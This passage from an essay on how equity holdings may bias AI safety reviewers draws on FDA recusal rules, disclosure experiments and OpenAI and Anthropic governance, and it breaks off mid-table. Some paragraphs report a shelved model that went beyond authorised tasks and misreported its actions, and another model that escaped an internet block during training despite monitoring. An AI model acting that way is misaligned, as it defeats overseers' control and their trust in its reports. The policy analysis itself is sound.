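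The revolt does show that employees can defeat a board in less than a week by threatening to leave together. A board that blocked an important release just before a tender offer would have to consider that threat, even if its own members owned no shares. Employees' equity could then affect the release decision without changing any safety reviewer's mind.

### Two researchers who were prepared to lose equity

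Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as its systems became more powerful. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

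After Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. His refusal may therefore have cost him nothing, but he could not have known that at the time, so it is strong evidence that he cared more about being able to speak than about the money. It is not evidence about the people who signed, who may have needed the money or had no wish to criticize the company. The agreements also show that a company that can cancel equity can use it to discourage former staff from talking about what they saw.

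Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. Staff must stay six months before any equity vests, so he left with none, according to *Scoop*, an Axios interview (Mills, 2026). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. In a social media post viewed more than 125 million times, he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Mint, *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*).

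The timing is the most informative part of his case. He published the post two months before his first shares would have vested, which suggests that money was not his main concern. But the value of what he gave up is not public. He also still has equity in OpenAI, where he used to work, so he probably depended less on the Anthropic shares than a new graduate would have. He criticized OpenAI just as harshly, but his claim to have nothing to gain applies only to Anthropic.

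Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so his resignation isn't evidence about how safety reviewers decide. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually start skipping steps in its oversight.

Both men made the news because they were unusual. People who stay another year for their next batch of shares don't usually announce it. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, and presumably after their stock had vested. If vesting dates delay resignations, company records could show departures clustering just after those dates. But they would not show whether the people who stayed had also become more lenient.

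### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

The most direct evidence about releases is OpenAI's decision in late September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model performed worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. It sometimes went beyond the task a user had authorized without asking, and did not always report its actions accurately. The news came out the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, an awkward time to withdraw a product.

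Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. She also said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Part of the trade-off was between persistence and obedience. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on hard tasks but did not want that to lead to unsafe or unauthorized behavior.

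The decision shows that people with equity do not always choose to release, since OpenAI's staff commonly have equity and the company gave up a planned launch. But their financial interest may also have favored caution. Business customers do not want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so these faults made GPT-6.1 Astra a worse product as well as a more dangerous one.

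The delay was also short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), two to seven weeks after the planned date for its predecessor. If the delay cost OpenAI 0.2% of the $1.25 trillion valuation at which it was raising money in November, the loss was $2.5 billion. In the worked example, caution is the profitable choice when a delay costs that little.

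An accident would also have been unusually damaging for OpenAI that month. Three days before the news, it had disclosed that another of its models had got around a block on internet access during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours. This came after the attack on Hugging Face in July. Another incident, involving a model that customers were using, could have brought new regulation or scared off investors.

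It is unclear who argued for what inside the company. No public account gives the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation on GPT-6.1 Astra or its members' equity holdings. If the group recommended release and the leadership overruled it, that would suggest something very different about the reviewers than if the group insisted on stopping.

OpenAI's earlier decisions about GPT-6 Astra are a somewhat better test, because the danger was mainly to people who were not its customers. On August 7, the company announced that the model might have critical hacking ability, expanded its safety tests, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On August 18, it announced a further pause in some model work. A few days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough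 that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Both companies were expected to go public, and both paid their staff in equity, yet they made opposite choices. One explanation is that Anthropic's models were safer or better guarded. Another is that Anthropic was closer to its listing and had more to lose from a pause. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi argued that the prospectus played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and concluded that it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. Amodei's promise on the day of the listing to take as long as necessary suggests otherwise, but Anthropic has not yet had to keep that promise as a public company.

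A stronger test of either company would be a model that customers badly wanted and that worked well for them, but that the company held back for many months because it could hurt other people. The reviewers, as shareholders, would then clearly gain from release and lose money by waiting.

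## Would disclosing the holdings help?

OpenAI has not published how much equity its reviewers hold, so nobody outside the company can check whether those with the most were the readiest to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Disclosure would supply that information. It is also cheap and forces nobody to sell, which may be why it appears in nearly every policy on conflicts of interest, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observed in *The Limits of Transparency*.

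How much disclosure would help depends on who receives it. Fellow reviewers have read the same test results and can challenge a colleague's interpretation. Directors and regulators usually work from a summary and a recommendation, and the public has only what the company publishes.

### Who sees a trial monitor's disclosure

Trial monitors disclose their interests mainly to the sponsor or institute that appoints them. Regulators may see the committee's records, but usually only later.

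Sponsors do not normally publish the declarations. The VIGOR board chair's Merck shares became widely known only when journalists investigated years later. Today, the federal database of payments to doctors would show his consulting contract but not his stock, because it leaves out shares in listed companies.

FDA discloses more about its advisory committees. If it grants a waiver to a member with a conflict of interest, it has to post the conflict and its reasons for the waiver online before the meeting.

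For trial monitors, disclosure mainly helps a sponsor or institute decide whether someone should serve. An AI developer that collected declarations from its safety reviewers but let all of them continue, whatever they declared, would be copying the disclosure without the decision it is meant to inform.

### The coin-jar experiment

Disclosure could improve a decision if the audience gave less weight to the advice, or if the adviser became more careful because people were watching. The adviser might also give up the interest to avoid having to declare it.

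Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested the first two possibilities by having students estimate how much money was in a jar of coins. The estimators saw the jar briefly from a distance, and student advisers who could examine it closely suggested a figure. Estimators earned more for accurate answers. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed high. The researchers told some estimators about this conflict and kept it from others.

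Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16.50 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested about $24. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but by less than the extra $4. They earned less than estimators who did not know, while their advisers earned more.

The researchers suggested two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice. They may also feel that they have done their duty by warning people, which the researchers called moral licensing. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), the same team found evidence for both. A partial remedy was to show people unbiased advice next to the biased advice so they could compare the two.

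Disclosure can also make people trust an adviser less but feel more pressure to follow the advice, because they now know what the adviser stands to gain. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports this effect in six experiments. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports four more experiments in which people worried that rejecting the advice would look like an accusation of dishonesty.

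Outside the laboratory, disclosure sometimes has little effect. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized trial in which some patients received a letter about their doctor's industry ties before an appointment. They knew more about the ties than the other patients, but they trusted their doctor just as much and were no more likely to cancel.

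### When disclosure improved advice

Later work by Sunita Sah, a researcher on several of these studies, is more favorable to disclosure. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) reports a series of studies with money at stake, in which disclosure reminded advisers of whatever standard they thought applied. The reminder made advice less biased when that standard was to put clients first, but more biased when advisers thought everyone was out for themselves.

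Disclosure may work best when advisers can avoid the conflict. Almost all earlier experiments had given advisers no choice about it. When Sah and George Loewenstein let them choose, the prospect of disclosure led them to avoid conflicts, according to Medical Xpress' *Nothing to declare* (2014).

Reviews of this research have not settled whether disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argued that the experiments in which it helped often made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. In medicine, a biased adviser is usually sincere, which makes the bias harder to notice and discount. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, recommended that policies move from revealing conflicts to resolving them. Cain's co-author Don Moore had reached much the same view after the coin-jar study, concluding in *COI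 disclosure not a surefire remedy* that "the real problems are the conflicts themselves".

### How far a release decision resembles the experiments

No published experiment seems to have tested disclosure on people who review AI models. The bad results from the coin jars are less worrying here because the students met once and had no reputation to protect, while a safety reviewer may advise the same board for years. A board also already knows that staff own shares and would learn only how many from a declaration, so both the good and the bad effects of disclosure may be smaller.

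Reputation may not be enough, however. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy repeated the coin-jar experiment with advisers who had a reputation to protect, and concluded that mandatory disclosure could still make matters worse. They thought a mandate might be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. An AI company's board usually has only one internal review group and can't switch to another.

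The reviewers' own standards may matter more. Many people join a safety team to protect the public, so a declaration might remind them of that duty before they read the test results. But if everyone in the group declares several million dollars and nobody steps aside, they may conclude that such stakes are acceptable. Confidence in one's own integrity offers little protection. *Deep Professionalism* (Sah, 2024) cites research in which a strong sense of professionalism was associated with more unethical behavior.

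It is also unclear how a board should discount a reviewer's recommendation to release a model. An estimator can subtract a few dollars from a suggested figure, but a reviewer's advice is often just yes or no.

Suppose directors think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. A careful reviewer clears 10% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones, so if she clears this model, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1.2%. If her shares have made her more lenient, and she clears 40% of dangerous models and 95% of safe ones, the chance after her clearance is about 4.5%. Directors who learn that she owns $10 million of shares don't know which of these figures to use, because nobody has measured how much that stake changes her judgment.

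Disclosure is more useful when the reviewer objects to a release. Under the same assumptions, a warning from the careful reviewer raises the estimated chance that the model is dangerous to 50%, and a warning from the lenient one raises it to 57%, because she rarely objects to a safe model. So directors who know that a reviewer would lose money from a delay should take her seriously when she asks for one.

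Directors who can read the test results can do better by checking the reasoning themselves or asking someone without shares to check it. The public usually can't do either. A published list of holdings would let people say a release looked suspicious but give them little basis for saying it was wrong.

### What a stock market listing reveals

Once a company lists in the United States, its directors, senior officers and anyone who owns more than 10% of a class of its shares must report their trades to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), generally within two business days. The rule covers officers who run a major part of the business or make company policy, whatever their title, so a Responsible Scaling Officer would not automatically have to report.

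Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, sold shares eight days after the company's listing. Rao's *SEC Form 4* (2026) shows that on November 27 he used options to buy 830,000 shares at about $1.30 each and sold them for about $75 million. He still had about 2 million shares and stock units, and options on 12.6 million more, including some in a trust.

The form also gives the vesting schedule for his main option grant, originally for 14 million shares. A quarter vested in April 2025, and another forty-eighth vests each month he stays. That is about 292,000 options a month, worth roughly $26 million at the price in late November. A board would need this kind of detail to know how much a reviewer would lose by resigning over a launch.

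The ownership table in Anthropic's prospectus is less complete. Such tables are meant mainly to show who controls a company, so they count only shares that a person can vote or sell, or could acquire within 60 days. The table listed about 9.5 million shares for Rao. His later form lists more than 14 million, even after the sale, largely because it includes equity he could not obtain within 60 days.

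The table can also overstate a financial interest. Financial Express reports that the table counts 4.6 million shares as Dario Amodei's because he can vote them, although they belong to donor-advised funds, which are accounts for charitable giving.

The table covers Anthropic's founders, at least two of whom have safety duties. Kaplan's include evaluating models and reducing risk, according to Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026). McCandlish is responsible for policies meant to reduce the technology's risks, according to The Week's *The new Anthropic multibillionaires*.

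The best public guide to the holdings of staff whom the table leaves out is an outside estimate by Hill.com, a firm that tracks shares in private companies. *5100 служители на Anthropic станаха милионери след борсовия дебют на компанията* (2026), a Bulgarian report in 24 Chasa based on CNN's coverage, gives the estimate that, at the offer price, about 5,100 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees had stakes worth more than $1 million. Up to 2,800 had more than $10 million, and about 600 had more than $100 million.

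If those estimates are right, about half the staff had at least $10 million, twice the hypothetical reviewer's $5 million. Hill.com's chief executive, Andrew Benson, said joining early mattered more than seniority, so outsiders cannot work out a reviewer's stake from a job title.

The same gap would probably remain if OpenAI went public. Its prospectus would show what Altman and the other directors own, but not normally what Safety Advisory Group members own. The head of safety's holdings would appear only if the company counted her among its top executives.

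Securities law also gives the public some warning of executives' sales. Listed companies must report each quarter whether directors or officers have adopted new trading plans, how long the plans last and how many shares they cover. Outsiders could compare the plans' dates with those of model releases. The company would have to collect the same information about staff reviewers itself.

### A disclosure rule for a review body

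The rule should cover everyone who votes on a recommendation, the staff who write the reports behind it, and the executive who makes the decision. A reviewer who has 60,000 shares at $90 each, a third of them unvested, might make the following declaration.

| Entry | Example | What it tells the board |
|---|---|---|
| Total value, including unvested equity | $1 million to $10 million | How her stake compares with her colleagues' |
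| Loss if the share price falls 10% | $540,000 | How much a setback would cost her |
| Next vesting date | 2,500 shares on January 15 | What she would lose by leaving before then |
| Planned sales | 10,000 shares in February | Whether she needs a good price soon |
| Equity in competitors | None | Whether she has an interest in the opposite direction |

If reviewers disclosed only the total value of their holdings, $1 million of options would look the same as $1 million of shares, even though the options would lose a larger percentage of their value if the share price fell.

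The value bands would need to be much wider than those in the trial rules. By Hill.com's estimate, a scale with a top band of "over $1 million" would put 96% of Anthropic's staff in that band. Bands divided at $1 million, $10 million and $100 million would put about 4% of staff in the lowest, 43% and 42% in the middle two, and 11% in the highest. Directors could then choose reviewers with smaller stakes, or at least avoid a panel made up entirely of people in the top band.

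Reviewers should make the declaration before they see any test results, and renew it for each model, since their vesting dates and planned sales will change. Sah's experiments suggest that a company lawyer or compliance officer should then pass the declaration to the directors, who should discuss the recommendation without the reviewer in the room. They would find it easier to disagree with her in private. The directors should also have the power to exclude her.

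Fellow reviewers could see one another's declarations in full. An outside regulator could see them on request, as FDA can with a monitoring committee's records. The public could see how many reviewers fall in each band, without names. Publicly naming wealthy employees who have access to unreleased models would be useful to blackmailers and foreign spies, and would do little to help outsiders judge a release.

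A disclosure rule would not change any reviewer's stake, salary or friendships, and it might lead some reviewers to feel that declaring their holdings was enough. The disclosures might be most useful as a record. If the company also kept each reviewer's recommendations, researchers could eventually test whether those with larger stakes were more willing to release models, much as Pham-Kanter did with FDA advisers' industry ties.

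Some reviewers might sell their shares to avoid declaring them, which would be the best result. But they can sell only if their employer allows it, and for now Anthropic's lock-up prevents most of its staff from selling more than a small part of their shares.

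## Could equity holders step aside, or be paid without equity?

A reviewer who cannot sell her shares could still recuse herself from the decision. Recusal works when most members of a group have no stake in the outcome and the few who do can leave without stopping the work. FDA's advisory committees usually meet these conditions, but the staff groups that review AI models usually don't, because developers pay nearly everyone in them partly in equity.

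### How FDA excludes members and grants waivers

Members of FDA advisory committees count as part-time government employees, so a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars them from taking part in matters that could affect their own finances or those of a spouse, minor child or outside employer. The agency can grant a waiver. Members fill in a financial form before each meeting, and FDA staff decide whether they may attend.

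Committees rarely lose many members to this process. According to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), FDA invited an average of about 29 members to each of 17 meetings of its opioid committees between 2018 and 2025. Members stepped aside 15 times, or about 3% of the invitations. FDA granted one waiver and, on seven occasions, admitted someone who had no financial conflict but whose relationships might have made them look partial.

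Under the procedure in FDA (2008), staff first asked whether the meeting focused on the interests of particular companies, and then whether its outcome would have a direct and predictable effect on something the member owned. The size of the gain or loss did not matter at that point, although small shareholdings and diversified mutual funds were exempt. If the remaining interests of the member, spouse and minor children exceeded $50,000 in total, FDA would not ordinarily consider a waiver, however much it needed the member's expertise.

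The $50,000 limit was a ceiling on waivers, so a member below it still needed one. Staff had to show that the committee could not reasonably get the same expertise elsewhere, usually by documenting a search for someone with fewer conflicts. FDA could also grant a limited waiver, which let the member speak but not vote.

It is unclear whether FDA staff still use this ceiling. GAO found that the FDA had not finalized its guidance on financial conflicts more than 13 years after a law required it, and had not told the public how it decides on such conflicts in the meantime.

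### What happened to vacancies

Congress tightened the rules in 2007, when it told FDA to reduce its rate of waivers each year until 2012. FDA acknowledged that the $50,000 ceiling, an additional restriction, would affect a significant fraction of its existing members, and PhRMA warned that it would exclude essential experts, according to HBW Insight (2008).

The Tan Sheet's *FDA Works To Fill Advisory Panel Seats While Tightening Conflict Rules* reports that about 30% of FDA's more than 600 committee seats were empty as the agency tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, and that many people thought the policy was partly to blame. But the agency filled many of the seats without loosening the rules. FDAnews' *FDA Advisory Panel Vacancies Fill as Hill Pushes Softer Conflict Rules* reports that vacancies on the medical device panels fell from 35% to 20% while Congress was still debating whether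 to loosen them.

Congress then removed the limits on waivers in 2012, when the vacancy rate reached 24%, according to Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform*. By September 2020 the rate was down to 14%. It rose to 21% a year later, according to FDA's *Fiscal Year 2021’s Advisory Committee Vacancies and Public Disclosures*, and to 28% by September 2024, according to FDA's *Fiscal Year 2024’s Advisory Committee Vacancies and Public Disclosures*. Waivers were not capped during that last rise, so strict conflict rules cannot be the main reason seats stay empty. In fiscal 2024, FDA contacted 762 people about attending particular meetings. Possible conflicts kept out 49 of them, and another 264 did not attend for other reasons.

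Recusal is a much bigger problem in a specialized field. FDA contacted 22 people about a February 2021 meeting on cancer drugs. Possible conflicts kept out nine, and another three could not come for other reasons. Of the ten who attended, four needed waivers and only six had no conflict.

### A group in which everyone holds equity

Suppose a developer's safety review group has seven members, with equity worth $30,000, $400,000, $2 million, $6 million, $15 million, $40 million and $150 million. If everyone with equity steps aside, nobody is left to give advice. If the company exempts stakes below $50,000, one person remains, almost certainly a recent hire. She would have to judge the work of senior colleagues by herself.

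The result also depends on whether the company counts unvested equity. Someone who joined last month may have an unvested grant worth $2 million. Counting only vested equity would exempt her and everyone else in their first year, while counting the whole grant might exempt nobody.

A much higher limit would not help at Anthropic. Hill.com estimates that about 96% of its staff had stakes worth more than $1 million when it listed. If the company picked seven employees at random, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least one had a smaller stake.

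The FDA can replace a conflicted cardiologist with one from another university, but any substitute from a developer's own staff will also be a shareholder. Courts handle a similar problem with the rule of necessity, which lets judges hear a case that affects all of them. The US Supreme Court relied on this rule in 1980 when it ruled on federal judges' pay. A developer could make the same argument, but its claim would be weaker because it created the necessity by paying everyone in equity.

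Section 208 would be stricter for AI company staff than the seven-member example suggests. It treats an employer's financial interests as the employee's own, so a reviewer who owned no shares would still have to step aside from a decision about her employer's model. FDA's 2008 guidance also counted a year's salary toward the $50,000 limit. These rules are meant for outsiders who come in for a day, and no employee of the company under review could meet them.

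Partial recusal is more practical. Staff with equity could write the reports and answer questions, and a few members without equity could discuss the recommendation and vote on it. This would copy FDA's limited waivers and NIAID's practice of letting a conflicted monitor advise without a vote. The voters would still depend on evidence that equity holders had selected and described, so they would need access to the raw test results. To get members without equity, the company would have to appoint outsiders or change how it pays some of its staff.

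### OpenAI's 2019 voting rule

OpenAI once had a recusal rule that avoided the seven-member problem by limiting in advance how many board members could have a stake. In March 2019 it set up a company, controlled by the original nonprofit, in which investors and staff could earn only a capped return. OpenAI (2019) announced that "only a minority of board members are allowed to hold financial stakes" at one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and staff might conflict with the nonprofit's mission.

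The nonprofit's board had eight members at the time, three of them employees. Under the rule, no more than three directors could hold stakes, so at least five could always vote.

The rule did not clearly cover model releases. A release can enrich investors and endanger the public, so it seems to fit the wording, but OpenAI's only example was a decision about payouts to investors and employees. OpenAI also did not say how the rule would apply to an indirect stake, such as that of Reid Hoffman, who sat on the board while his charitable foundation was an investor in the company.

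The rule seems to have had a narrow reach, since Ilya Sutskever had a stake when he voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Either the board did not see that decision as a conflict between investors and the mission, or it no longer applied the rule in its original form.

OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company in October 2025. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms on which the state agreed not to object. A majority of the new company's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no interest that could compromise their judgment. The board decides who meets this test. The terms do not expressly bar directors from owning shares, or bar directors who own shares from voting.

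On safety and security, the terms instead require directors to consider only the mission, not the financial interests of stockholders. This duty is broader than the 2019 rule because it clearly covers safety decisions and applies to every director. It is also much harder to enforce, because an outsider can check whether a director who voted owned shares, but nobody can check whether the shares influenced her. The experiments on auditors suggest that she might not know either.

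As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Our structure*, its public account of its governance, did not mention the 2019 voting rule. The conflict-of-interest policies that the California terms require may still include a similar rule. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, called on OpenAI to say which directors it considers independent and what standard it uses.

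### Paul Christiano's recusal

A more recent recusal involving OpenAI protects the US government. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. He is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself in that job from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

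The second part of the undertaking is more demanding. If he had stepped aside only when the government tested OpenAI's models, he could still have judged competitors' models, and a harsh report on one of them might help OpenAI. Section 208 would probably have required him to step aside from at least some of this work anyway, because it treats an organization's financial interests as those of any official who serves as its director, and the Foundation owns a large part of OpenAI.

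The undertaking keeps Christiano's tie to OpenAI from influencing the government's work. It doesn't cover OpenAI's own release decisions, which he will take part in as a member of the Safety and Security Committee. The government also loses his help with evaluating frontier models, which was a large part of his work there. The center can spare him only if it has other people who can do that work.

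### What reviewers would gain under different kinds of pay

If reviewers cannot step aside, a company could remove their equity and let them continue reviewing. The next table uses the earlier hypothetical reviewer, who holds $5 million of shares. A delay reduces the company's value by 2%, and a release carries a 0.5% chance of an accident that reduces it by 60%.

| Arrangement | What still depends on the company's value | Average gain from release |
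|---|---|---|
| She keeps her shares | $5 million | $85,000 |
| She sells half before the review | $2.5 million | $42,500 |
| She pledges 80% to charity | $1 million of her own money | $17,000 |
| She swaps the shares for a broad fund with 3% in her employer | $150,000 | $2,550 |
| She swaps the shares for cash | Nothing | $0 |
| She swaps the shares for cash and would lose a $200,000 bonus after an accident | Nothing | −$1,000 |

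These figures leave out her salary and her career, which also depend on the company.

### Cash pay and the bank rule

Banks have faced a similar problem. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, endorsed a 2009 set of principles on bankers' pay. One is that the pay of staff who control risk should be independent of the business areas they oversee. For example, an officer who checks a bank's mortgage desk should not get a larger bonus because the desk sold more mortgages.

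The principle does not forbid risk staff from owning the bank's shares. This may not matter much at a large bank, where a single desk, such as mortgages, might bring in only a tenth of the profit. But Anthropic earns nearly all its revenue from its models, so a reviewer's shares work much like a bonus from the desk she is checking. To achieve the bank rule's purpose, a developer like this would have to go beyond its wording and pay reviewers in cash or some other asset.

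Paying reviewers' bonuses in cash does little good if the executive in charge of the launch decides the amounts. The California terms require OpenAI's company board to have a compensation committee made up only of independent directors. The terms do not require this committee to set safety reviewers' pay, but a committee like it could.

Cash pay can also discourage a reviewer from opposing a launch, because she would lose it if she were dismissed. Opposing a launch cost the hypothetical reviewer an expected $50,000 in lost salary, and that would rise to $150,000 if the company added $1 million a year to replace her equity. Unvested equity creates the same fear of loss, so cash is neither better nor worse in this respect. The company would also have to protect her job, for example by requiring the board's consent to dismiss a safety reviewer and promising her two years' pay if she were dismissed.

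No frontier developer seems to have announced that it pays its safety reviewers only in cash. The main objection is that doing so would make recruitment harder. OpenAI said in 2019 that it wanted to attract employees with "startup-like equity", and a salary cannot multiply in value the way such equity can. Anthropic's finance chief, for example, sold shares in November for about 70 times what he paid.

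This objection is weaker for people who join now. At a value of around $2 trillion, Anthropic would have to reach $20 trillion for new shares to grow tenfold. A company could also offer reviewers units in a broad stock market fund, so that their savings would grow with the economy but they would have almost no financial stake in a particular launch. US ethics rules exempt diversified mutual funds for the same reason.

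The cost would be small. If a developer paid each of 40 reviewers an extra $1 million a year, it would spend $40 million a year, about 0.05% of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised when it listed. Some excellent candidates would still prefer equity. Those who accepted cash would probably care more than average about the work and might be more cautious, which might be acceptable to a company that wanted a check on its launches.

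### Selling before the review

A company that stopped paying staff in equity would still have to deal with the equity they already own. The law on FDA advisers covers only current interests, so an adviser who sells her shares before a meeting no longer has a disqualifying interest in them. The FDA may still consider whether her past ties make her look partial.

An AI reviewer who sold her vested shares would still have a stake in the company through her unvested ones. If she had 60,000 shares at $90, a third of them unvested, she could sell the 40,000 vested shares for $3.6 million. The company could then replace the other 20,000 with $1.8 million in cash, paid on the original vesting dates. She would still have a reason to stay, but the payment would no longer depend on the next model's success. To avoid insider trading, she should sell when she joins the review group and before she sees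 any test results.

A blind trust is a weaker version of the same idea. She would transfer her shares to a trustee, who could sell them and reinvest the money without telling her. But she would know what she had put in, so until she had good reason to think the trustee had sold the shares, she would have the same interest in their price as before.

Tax is a common objection to selling. If the shares cost her almost nothing, selling $5 million of them would bring a US federal tax bill of about $1.2 million, and states such as California would add more. But she would normally owe this tax whenever she sold, so the drawback is having to pay it early. The government generally taxes stock units as income when the employee receives the shares, so selling those shares straight away adds little or no tax.

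Under federal law, full-time government officials who must sell assets to avoid a conflict of interest can defer the capital gains tax if they reinvest the money in assets such as Treasury bonds or diversified funds. Congress could extend this rule to safety reviewers at AI companies, or the companies could compensate them for the cost.

Divesting is harder when shares can't be freely sold. The banks that managed Anthropic's listing can generally release shareholders from a lock-up early, and a few dozen reviewers would sell too little to affect the price. OpenAI's shares are not listed, but the company has bought back shares from staff before and could offer to buy its reviewers' shares at the latest price.

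Equity holders might well refuse to sell. Not For Private Gain cites reports that OpenAI plans to go public in 2027 or sooner, and staff can see what happened at Anthropic. A reviewer who sold 40,000 Anthropic shares at the spring price of $58.90 would have received about $2.1 million less than the shares were worth when trading opened in November. The company could promise to pay her such a difference later, but she would then have the same interest in the share price that the sale was meant to end. It would be easier to choose new reviewers from outside and never grant them equity.

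### Pay that waits for the safety record

A company could also hold back part of a reviewer's pay until people have used the model for some time. Banks do this with employees who take large risks. The Financial Stability Board's 2009 standards suggest deferring around 40% to 60% of such employees' variable pay for at least three years, so that losses have time to appear.

This is hard to copy because accidents are rare. If the chance of an accident is 0.5%, a reviewer who would lose a $200,000 bonus after one has an expected loss of $1,000. If she also kept her $5 million of shares, the bonus would reduce her average gain from release from $85,000 to $84,000. To cancel the gain entirely, the company would have to put $17 million of her pay at risk. Deferred pay could therefore supplement the removal of equity but not replace it.

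It could also encourage the wrong behavior. A reviewer who loses money after an accident but not after an unnecessary delay has a reason to object to every model. Once a model is released, she also has a reason to overlook signs that it has caused harm, though she may be one of the few people able to recognize them.

A company could avoid some of this by rewarding the quality of the review instead of the outcome. Two years after a release, an outside panel could compare the reviewer's report with the test results she had at the time. She would keep her deferred pay if she had described the evidence accurately, even if an unlikely accident had happened, and lose it if she had left out a failed test, even if nothing had gone wrong. A panel checking Merck's VIGOR trial this way would have asked why the published results left out three heart attacks among patients on Vioxx. The panel's members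 would also need to hold no equity in the company.

### Pledges to donate

Pledging to give shares away removes less of a person's interest than selling them, even if the person keeps the pledge. Under the assumptions in the table, the 20% of his Anthropic shares that Jared Kaplan has not pledged would gain an average of about $67 million from a release. He would also have an interest in the size of his future donations.

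A completed gift is better than a pledge, because the shares no longer belong to the donor. But if they go into a donor-advised fund, she still has a reason to want a high price until the fund sells them. In the United States, a donor generally pays no capital gains tax on shares she gives to charity, so the tax objection largely disappears. The lock-up may still apply, because charities that receive locked-up shares usually have to accept the same restrictions.

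For a founder with billions of dollars in shares that he cannot yet sell, recusal may be the only remedy for now. Recusing one officer is more feasible than recusing a whole group. Anthropic could give the Responsible Scaling Officer's part in each release decision to a deputy without equity. But the deputy would still work for the founders, who could overrule or replace her unless the board protected her position.

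## Are board members and trustees without shares disinterested?

A reviewer without equity still needs someone above her who will support her if she objects to a launch. At OpenAI and Anthropic, some of the people who could do this are outsiders. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), made up of directors of its nonprofit, can halt a release. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) own none of its shares and can elect most of its board. Both groups have a less direct financial interest in a release than staff do. But people can have an interest in a release without owning shares, and the SSC's nonprofit owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI.

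### How OpenAI's committee began

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, two weeks after the two leaders of its research on controlling future AI systems resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products." The committee had 90 days to review the company's safety practices and recommend improvements.

The first members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee were poorly placed to judge the company's safety practices. Four were directors, including Sam Altman, who made the final decision on releases. The other five were senior employees, including the chief scientist and the head of preparedness. The EMA's guideline for clinical trial monitors would have excluded Altman and these five because they worked for the company.

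When the review ended in September 2024, OpenAI removed Altman and the staff from the committee. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who had joined the board a month earlier, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora, Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. OpenAI said the committee would receive briefings on the safety tests of major models and could delay a release. The nonprofit's board set out the committee's powers in a resolution dated September 15, which OpenAI does not seem to have published.

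### The agreements with the attorneys general

Until October 2025, OpenAI could have undone these changes by itself. When it wanted to reorganize, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have sued to stop it. They agreed not to object in return for 20 commitments. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had investigated for a year and a half and won concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized."

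Since then, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled the for-profit OpenAI Group and appointed its directors. The next table covers the safety and conflict-of-interest paragraphs in the agreement with the California Attorney General. Delaware's terms are much the same.

| Paragraph | What OpenAI agreed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
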